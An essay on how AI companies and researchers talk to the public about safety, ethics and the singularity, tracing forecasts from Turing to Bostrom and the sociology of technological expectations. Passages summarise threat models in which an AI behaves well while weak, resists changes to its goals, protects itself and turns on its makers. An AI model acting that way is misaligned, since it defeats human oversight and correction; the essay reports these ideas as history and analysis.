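# How AI Developers Talk to the Public about Safety, Ethics and the Singularity, and What It Does to Trust and Expectations

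## Who speaks for AI development, and what do they mean by safety, ethics and the singularity?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and their employees, often tell the public what the technology will become and how it might go wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading companies, publish blog posts and long safety documents. Their chief executives write essays and appear on podcasts, and some of their staff post warnings on social media, occasionally when they resign. Here, a developer is either a company that builds AI or a researcher or executive who works on advanced AI and speaks publicly about it. Outreach is anything developers address to people outside the field.

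Researchers have made public predictions about thinking machines for seventy years, and since about 2000 some of them have added warnings. By the summer of 2026, a few company leaders were speaking as if some of these predictions were already coming true. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Axios's *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) collected similar remarks from Elon Musk and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Researchers can test whether such statements change what people believe about AI or how much they trust the companies. But the AI industry includes many speakers, and terms such as "safety", "ethics" and "the singularity" have more than one meaning.

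### The speakers

A company speaks when it publishes in its own name. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in a statement on political advocacy, writing that no outside political group represents its views and asking people to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly.

When executives write under their own names, it is harder to tell whether they are speaking for their companies. In January 2025, Altman announced on his personal blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build human-level AI, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* The post did not commit OpenAI to anything, but few readers would have distinguished his views from the company's. Employees more often say that they are speaking for themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, prefaced a September 2026 post about extinction risk by saying he was writing in a personal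 capacity, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

In principle, academics comment from outside the AI companies. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026), published on a University of Sydney site, disputed Altman's remark before the end of the month. Other papers combine university and company affiliations. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from a non-profit (the Center for AI Safety), universities such as Oxford and Stanford, and companies including LG AI Research. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh both give addresses at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kasirzadeh also gives one at Google DeepMind.

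### Why an employee's post and a company's statement differ in weight

A company's statements commit it, sometimes legally. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also appeared to apply to few developers at first. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and Musk's xAI as publicly known to be covered.

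Securities law also shapes what AI developers say about risk. Anthropic's registration statement for its 2026 share offering had more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The company also told investors that its stance on safety might bring political backlash, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Because investors can sue over a material omission, a company has good reason to take such a document seriously, and its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Readers therefore learn little from the list about how likely the company's leaders think extinction is.

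An employee's post commits only its author, and its value comes from what the author has seen and stands to lose. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter signed by thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in June 2024, argues that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the risks, have only weak duties to share it, and use confidentiality agreements that keep staff quiet. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

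Sacrifices like these make a warning more believable, but they also affect who gives one. People who resign in public are not a random sample of their colleagues, and former employees may stay silent because a contract requires it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raised the worry that agreements not to criticise the company still bound some former staff who had moved into safety evaluation or AI policy. California's law protects only some disclosures. LawAI explains that it covers staff who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Those categories do not include posting on social media.

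Current employees, however, can tell the public what their colleagues think, which companies seldom do. Marks wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. This is one person's impression, and outsiders cannot check it. The July 2026 letter that Nolan describes is better evidence of how widespread the concern is. More than 1,300 staff at leading AI companies signed it, calling for tools to slow automated AI development. That number is a minimum, since it leaves out anyone who agreed but was afraid to sign.

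### The channels

| Channel | Usual speakers | Direct audience |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and podcasts | Executives, academics | People already curious about technology |
| Essays | Executives, researchers | Followers of the field, journalists |
| Company blogs | Companies | Customers, journalists, policy staff |
| System cards | Companies | Specialists, regulators |
| Testimony | Executives, former employees | Legislators |
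| Open letters | Staff, academics, non-profits | Journalists, officials |
| Social media | Anyone | Followers, then strangers through reposts |

System cards are documents that companies release with a model to report its abilities, tests and known risks. Few people outside the field read them. California lets developers publish the risk summaries it requires in system cards, so the texts with the strongest legal basis are probably among the least read.

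The rest of the public mostly depends on journalists, who choose what to pass on. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a podcaster that AI had already reached human level, judged by the podcaster's test of whether it could build a $1 billion company. That answer made headlines. In the same conversation, as Kahn points out, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero, but people who saw only the headlines would not know that.

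Insiders use several channels at once. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, idealistic employees who meet obstacles inside a company turn to a reporter or an open letter, as happened at Meta and in Google's AI ethics team before OpenAI. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate committee that he resigned because he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions on its own, and he attached the *Right to Warn* letter to his testimony. Insiders can also reach the public through social media without going through the press. PBS reported that when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though that figure doesn't show how many read them in full.

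### Singularity, AGI and other contested words

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which humans can no longer predict or control machine-driven progress. The idea owes most to the mathematician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge. Speakers use the word for quite different events. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised it in a 2005 book, expected an unmistakable break, with humans and computers merging around 2045. Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" describes a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, notes that under Altman's version any new capability could count as a further sign that the transformation has arrived. This makes the claim very hard to prove wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential".

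One way a singularity might come about is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI able to improve AI sets off a rapid chain of further improvements. Whether the improvements keep growing depends on how much each round adds to the next. Suppose the first round adds 100 units and each later round adds 0.8 times as much as the one before. The gains shrink (100, 80, 64) and their total never passes 500. If the ratio is 1.2, the gains grow (100, 120, 144) until something else stops them, such as a shortage of chips. So a company can truthfully say that its AI helps build the next model without having shown that an explosion is under way. In August 2026 Axios judged that the industry had not fully automated AI development, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

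Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Beyond that, definitions part ways:

- OpenAI's 2018 charter requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly set the bar at technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.
- Hendrycks and colleagues ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. On their scale GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%.

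A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate a definition fitted to their own plans and their own account of the risks. Even if that charge is set aside, the differences are enough to confuse a lay audience. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differences in definition. A newspaper reader who sees two executives give different dates has no way to tell whether they disagree about the timing or are using different definitions.

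Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Most researchers treat it as a much higher milestone than AGI, though popular discussion often blurs the two.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. It is easily confused with "catastrophic risk", for which California's law sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. A company could publish a complete assessment of catastrophic risk in that sense without mentioning extinction.

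### Safety and ethics

"AI safety" and "AI ethics" have different histories, although both terms suggest preventing AI from doing harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence and extinction. Engineers then turned these worries into technical problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward or how to supervise one that outperforms its supervisors. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and its researchers ask whom an automated system harms and whose interests it serves.

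A safety researcher studying software that screens job applicants might worry that it will behave erratically on applications unlike those in its training data, while an ethics researcher might worry that it will work as intended and reproduce the employer's past discrimination.

The two camps quarrel partly over attention. Critics on the ethics side object that talk of extinction draws money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Those on the engineering side complain that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

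Two studies have measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But they sorted papers by keyword, and by the same method 51% of authors with two or more papers had used both safety and ethics terms across their papers, which suggests a more porous boundary. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,555 papers and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field. Much of that disengagement is probably because the papers had little reason to mention the other field's topics, as when a paper on the inner workings of a neural network doesn't discuss facial recognition. Only 32 papers were classed as openly confrontational. The two fields also share problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

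Outreach rarely separates social harms from existential risks. *Right to Warn* lists entrenched inequality, misinformation and human extinction in a single sentence about risk. When a pollster asks people whether they worry about AI safety, some may think of biased hiring and others of human extinction.

### What a message can change, and how to find out

Suppose an AI company publishes an essay warning that its future systems could escape human control. The essay might affect a reader's awareness (whether she has heard of the danger), her expectations (what she believes AI will do, when, and with what benefit or harm), or her trust (her willingness to rely on the company).

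These can vary independently. She may hear the warning and dismiss it as science fiction. She may believe it and trust the company more for its candour, or less because it keeps building the technology it warns about. Her trust is also separate from the company's trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves that trust. The California Legislature included in its law a finding that public trust would benefit from access to information about advanced AI. That is a forecast, and it could prove wrong if the information is alarming.

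One way to measure the essay's effect is a randomised experiment, called a survey experiment when the message is part of a questionnaire. A researcher recruits 2,000 people, randomly assigns half to read the essay and half to read an article about gardening, and then asks everyone whether loss of control over AI is a serious risk. Suppose 42% of the essay group say yes, against 34% of the gardening group. Because the groups were assigned at random, the essay is the most likely cause of the 8-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The experiment would not show whether anyone would have read the essay unprompted, or whether the effect would last a month.

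She can study the essay's effect under real conditions with a before-and-after survey. She questions the same 1,000 people a week before publication and a week after, and the share who see a serious risk rises from 34% to 39%. That 5-point rise also includes the effects of anything else that happened in those two weeks, such as a hacking incident in the news or the first interview, which may have set people thinking. She could compare people who read the essay with people who did not, but the readers chose to read it and may well have been more worried to begin with.

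A poll trend, in which pollsters put the same question to a fresh sample every few months, is coarser. Suppose the share of people who were worried was 28%, 31% and 34% before the essay and 37% after it. Worry has grown, but at the same pace as before, so the trend shows no visible effect of the essay.

An experiment and a poll trend can therefore show different results without either being wrong. If the essay raises support among its readers by 8 points and one adult in twenty reads it, the national figure rises by 0.4 points (8 × 0.05). An ordinary poll would not detect a change that small, but it could detect a larger one if press coverage carried the message to people who hadn't read the essay.

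## What did AI researchers tell the public before 2015?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer could pass for a person in roughly 30% of five-minute typed conversations. He guessed that the work would take sixty programmers fifty years, as the roboticist Brooks notes in a history of the field. The researchers who named artificial intelligence five years later expected faster progress.

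### The first promises

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned for ten men to study artificial intelligence for two months at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their list of problems included language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves, and they expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these in one summer. They thought computers were already powerful enough to do far more, and that the main obstacle was a shortage of good programs.

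The Dartmouth proposal was a request for money from the Rockefeller Foundation rather than public outreach, and it gave no date for a machine as capable as a person. Robert Morison, a director at the foundation, doubted that he could fund anything so visionary, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Dartmouth workshop*. The 1956 meeting gave the field its name and brought its future leaders together, but most of the problems listed in the proposal remained unsolved for decades.

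Newspapers took the subject to a much larger audience in July 1958, after the US Navy sponsored a demonstration of the perceptron. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed it as a network of simple units that learned to sort images by strengthening some of its connections. One paper ran the headline "Shades of Frankenstein!", according to Dartmouth's *A Forgotten Pioneer of AI, Recovered Through Poetry and Biography* (2026). Rosenblatt later blamed the press for much of the hostility he met from other scientists. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and insisted that a perceptron was a model of the brain and that inventing artificial intelligence was not his main aim.

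Rosenblatt's own words from 1958 make that defence hard to accept in full. Writing in his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced the imminent birth of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The results he described were much narrower. After training on 100 squares and 100 circles, a small perceptron should correctly label 92% of the shapes it had already seen and 85% of new ones. Without a trainer, the basic version drifted into giving the same answer to everything. According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, he also claimed that year that engineers could build brains that would reproduce on an assembly line and be conscious of their existence. punctum books' *Perceptron* blames the machine's funders, the press and Rosenblatt himself for overselling it, which seems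 fair.

Film from the mid-1960s shows a researcher teaching the machine to tell men from women. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the machine mistakes George Harrison of the Beatles for a woman because of his hair. Rosenblatt was decades too early, but today's AI descends from the kind of network he was promoting.

### Simon, Minsky and the *Life* article

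Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, said in a 1957 talk that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and write music that critics found beautiful. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the talk.

Simon's most famous forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the early forecasts against their originals for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI at all, because Simon went on to say that he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work such as driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face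 service.

That reading is a little generous. Comparative advantage is about who should do a job, given what else they could be doing. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still leaves the typing to him. Similarly, people might keep doing some jobs even if machines could do all of them. Simon's claim about what the technology could do was therefore as bold as it sounds, and it had not come true by either date.

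The most notorious forecast of the period was attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT, who may never have made it. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, told readers of *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and soon have "incalculable" powers. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this too hopeful and asked for 15 years.

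Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gathers other reasons to doubt it. The article describes the robot rolling down a corridor and pushing a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, who helped build the robot, said his team was switching computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Minsky and Raphael had reputations to protect, but readers can check some of the article's errors for themselves. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's own writing from 1967 is a safer guide to his views. He wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

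The same doubt applies to the warnings that Darrach attributed to Minsky. In the article, Minsky worries that machines designing better machines "could get out of control". He says that nobody could simply unplug a computer that ran a country's economy or defences, and that people, if lucky, might survive as pets. Darrach also wrote that a computer might override its ethical instructions without malice. Whoever wrote these passages, a mass-market magazine had printed much of the case for AI risk by 1970.

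| Forecast | Date implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: passes for a person in about 30% of short conversations | About 2000 | Missed; language models did better than this in the 2020s |
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965: machines capable of any human work | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Missed |
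| Minsky, 1970 (disputed): average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |

These statements were unusually bold even then. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when they expected adult human-level intelligence. By Muehlhauser's count, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also finds the surveyed researchers more cautious than six well-known early forecasters. The survey came after some of the early disappointments, which may explain part of the gap. But people who heard only from the field's most quotable members would have got a misleading idea of what most researchers thought.

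### Two early dissenters

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, was warning the public about automation before AI had a name. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to *Dartmouth workshop*, John McCarthy, the lead organiser at Dartmouth, wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener argued that a learning machine can find strategies its makers did not foresee and act on them before people can step in. The makers therefore have to be sure at the outset that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He often illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, replied in the same journal that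 a machine has no will of its own. But Wiener's argument applies to any machine that is good at reaching a badly chosen goal, whether or not it has a will.

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. His secretary, who knew how it worked, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy, and Darrach's article describes one of them, Kenneth Colby, building a computer psychiatrist at Stanford. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not hand some jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, to computers, however capable the machines become. McCarthy criticized the book in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book".

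Wiener's worry about misdirected goals resembles the concerns of modern AI safety, while Weizenbaum's is closer to AI ethics. Neither man's argument depended on a predicted date, so the failed forecasts did not weaken it.

### How the singularity reached the public

After about 1973, as funding fell in Britain and the United States, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and might take five to 500 years. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Minsky in 1982 calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. The next boom, in the 1980s, was mostly in commercial programs for narrow tasks. By 1986, one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year.

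The more dramatic idea survived at the edge of the field. It came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. His 1965 article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" reasons as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
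3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is then the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The fourth step is the weak point, because it follows only if the gains grow from one round of improvement to the next. The condition about docility takes up half a sentence, though it later became the main subject of AI safety.

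Good also kept revising his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he said 1978. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. He opened the 1965 article by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In 1998, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

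Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught computer science at San Diego State University, gave the idea its popular name. He had used the word "singularity" in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, and he set out the full case in a 1993 lecture at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He said that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era" would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could arise in several ways, including through large computer networks that "wake up" and direct links between brains and machines. He doubted that anyone could confine it for long. He also thought a ban would fail, because every government and company would fear that a rival was ignoring it.

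Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, based his forecast on graphs, whereas Vinge had relied mainly on judgement. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 had bought since about 1900, from mechanical calculators to microchips. On a logarithmic scale, the points rose steadily and even curved upwards. He extended the line until it reached his estimate for a human brain, about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and allowed some years for scientists to work out how the brain's "software" operates. From this he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

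Exponential growth makes such dates look reliable. Suppose $1,000 buys 10⁹ calculations per second and the figure doubles every year. Reaching 10¹⁶, the estimate for the brain, takes about 23 doublings, or 23 years. If the brain needs a thousand times more, the date moves by only ten years. The doubling time matters much more. If the figure doubles every two years, the original 23 years become 46. The graph also doesn't show whether anyone will know how to program the hardware when it arrives, and the 1955 Dartmouth proposal had named the inability to write the programs as the main obstacle.

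Kurzweil was mostly an optimist, though he discussed the dangers at length. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* in 2000 that talking to Kurzweil had alarmed him, and he urged scientists to give up some lines of research.

### The Singularity Institute and its Summits

In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the development of AI, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Yudkowsky later said he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. He came to believe that intelligence does not guarantee this, and that greater intelligence would make a machine with the wrong goals more effective at pursuing them. By 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, it was concentrating on how to prevent such a disaster,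 a subject most AI scientists then ignored.

Its main way of reaching the public was the Singularity Summit, which Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started at Stanford University in 2006. The institute held one every year until 2012, in the San Francisco area or New York. Tom Abate of the *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first a "coming-out party" for transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits. Speakers at that first summit also included two critics of Kurzweil's vision, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Later summits featured Vinge, the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the quiz champion Ken Jennings, who had just lost to an IBM computer.

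The Summits probably mattered more for bringing specialists and investors together than for their effect on the expectations of people who never attended. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind to build advanced AI. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, they used the event, which was run by an organisation that warned about such AI, to reach Thiel, who became one of their first investors.

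### Speaking widely or working quietly

Mainstream researchers were uneasy about this attention. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, convened a panel of scientists to discuss long-term risks. Most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and the panel's interim recommendation was to explain to the public why radical outcomes were unlikely. *The New York Times* covered the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

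People who took the risk seriously also disagreed about publicity. Talks and essays brought the institute donors and recruits, which mattered because hardly anyone was working on the problem. But in a 2011 paper, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, described an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to a dangerous idea, even one that is already public, can help the people most inclined to use it. Telling the world that superintelligence would bring enormous power might start a race to build it.

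In December 2012 the institute sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University, a business-oriented teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, who later traced the early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, shifted its effort from building a movement towards mathematical research on how to make advanced AI safe.

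The institute also questioned whether long-range warnings do any good. MIRI's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013) proposes studying *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that warned of economic and environmental collapse, to find out whether its projections were roughly right, whether anyone followed its advice, and what resulted. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined a discussion of the institute's strategy the same year.

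By then MIRI's researchers were also wary of predicting dates for AI. Armstrong and MIRI's Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts contradicted one another and did no better than amateurs, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. Muehlhauser cautions that about 70% of the forecasts in a closely related collection came from only three groups: the first AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The pattern may therefore reflect those groups more than experts in general.

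### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a wide audience. It reported surveys in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, but its argument did not depend on when such AI would arrive. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about making paperclips. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to protect itself, resist changes to that goal and gather resources, because these help with nearly any task. It might also behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers once they could no longer stop it. Bostrom concluded that people would have to solve the problem of control before they built such a machine, and might get only one attempt.

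Wiener, Good and Yudkowsky had already said much of this. Bostrom put it in a scholarly book from a university press, and admitted in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong. Critics objected that he imagined a single machine gaining power very quickly, when engineers would have years of experience with weaker systems first. This objection is mainly about how fast AI improves, and the book also considers slower scenarios.

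In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two colleagues wrote in *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. That August, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Timeline of AI safety* records that Bill Gates and Sam Altman also spoke publicly about the danger in this period. In December 2015 Musk, Altman and several researchers founded OpenAI.

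## Did that early outreach shape what the public came to expect?

Bostrom's book reached some of the richest people in technology within months. It is harder to say whether sixty years of forecasts and warnings had changed what ordinary people expected, because pollsters rarely asked. Sociologists have studied how promises about new technologies work, but mostly among researchers, companies and funders.

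### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations is the study of how beliefs about a future technology affect what people do now. In an early work in the field, Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. A researcher describes a future in which the technology works. Van Lente's formula, which Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, quote, was "by sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate".
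2. Funders take an interest. Their money creates a "protected space" where people can work on the idea before it has to earn its keep.
3. The promise becomes an agenda, as funders and researchers decide which functions to build and which projects to pay for.
4. The agenda becomes a requirement. Researchers who took the money have to deliver, and rivals feel that they cannot stay out.
5. Funders compare the results with the promise. They may accept a shortfall and back a revised promise, or they may withdraw.

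Van Lente's own case study was membrane technology, the fine filtering of liquids and gases. The engineers he met kept asking what Shell or Japan was planning and talked about missing the boat. One told him that membranes must be worth taking seriously, since someone from a university was now writing their history.

Disappointment is likely because researchers have good reason to promise a lot at the start. The innovation scholars Geels and Smit argued in 2000 that forecasters aim high to attract sponsors and get a subject onto the agenda, and that ignorance explains little of this. Brown and Michael point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that promises matter most before a product has proved its worth, because investors then have little else to go on. But funders later judge the work by the claims that won their money. Borup, Brown and colleagues warn in *The sociology of expectations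 in science and technology* (2006) that people who promise something can be "held to future account" and lose credibility.

Expectations can recover after such a collapse. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe cycles of hype and disappointment in which people suddenly stop coordinating around expectations that later return, sometimes with almost the same content.

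Some promises help make themselves true. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chipmakers planned their research around his forecast, which helped keep it accurate. Pollock and Williams object to concluding from this that any forecast would come true if enough trusted people repeated it. Chipmakers still had to find ways to make smaller transistors. Pollock and Williams also doubt that all promises are equally risky for those who make them. Anyone could check in 1967 whether a computer was chess champion, as Simon had predicted, but nobody can yet check Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045.

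### Did broken promises cause the funding cuts?

Machine translation fits the theory well. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, and the project's leader suggested that the problem might be largely solved within three to five years. US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation. In 1966 a government advisory committee reported that it was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and most of the funding ended.

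The best-known case, the 1973 Lighthill report, is less clear-cut. Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review AI. Lighthill (1972), in *Lighthill Report*, set out to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading its literature. He approved of factory automation and of computing as a tool for psychology and neurology, but the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that he was dismissive of "pure" AI research.

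Lighthill did hold researchers to their promises. He wrote that most people in the field were disappointed with its first 25 years, and he cited letters from respected scientists who said machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. The council published his review in 1973 in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report*, a symposium that included comments from several scientists, among them Donald Michie, who led the study of machine intelligence at Edinburgh. The BBC also broadcast a debate in which Lighthill argued against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. British support for AI then shrank to a handful of universities.

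But the council had other reasons for caution. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered this apparently independent review in advance, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. According to the Royal Society, the council was also worried about costs. The failed forecasts gave Lighthill a good argument, but the council might have wanted savings even if researchers had promised less.

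In 1969, the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have a direct military purpose. This put pressure on open-ended computer science regardless of what the field's leaders had predicted.

The cuts were also smaller than the usual story of a 1970s "AI winter" implies. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes that story in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. By his count, membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, though, and he accepted on the TWiT podcast that the leading laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon went through a funding "frost". He writes in Communications of the ACM that the real winter began when a government-funded bubble burst in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.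 The slump that followed lasted two decades.

That later boom matches van Lente's account better than the events of 1973 do. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent "Fifth Generation" computers, and the American and British governments, afraid of being left behind, started programmes of their own. Britain was funding AI again about ten years after the Lighthill report. None of the programmes achieved its grander aims.

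So early promises brought in money, and disappointment was one of several reasons funders withdrew it. But research councils read proposals and hired reviewers, while most people heard about AI through the press, if at all.

### What the press passed on

In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore (2020) gathered 1,240 articles from *Scientific American* and about 600 from *New Scientist*, which began in 1956. The articles covered 1950 to 1975, and Natale and Ballatore closely read about 100 from each magazine.

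They found three habits in the magazines' coverage of AI. Writers described machines in human terms, as in a 1971 headline, "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling", about a machine with a sense of touch. Writers also treated present failures as future achievements. In 1964, one contributor had no doubt that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in busy parts of cities, and a 1960 article described cancer as an error in a feedback system and suggested that AI might help cure it. The magazines also gave space to sceptics throughout. In 1951, the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as a brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it.

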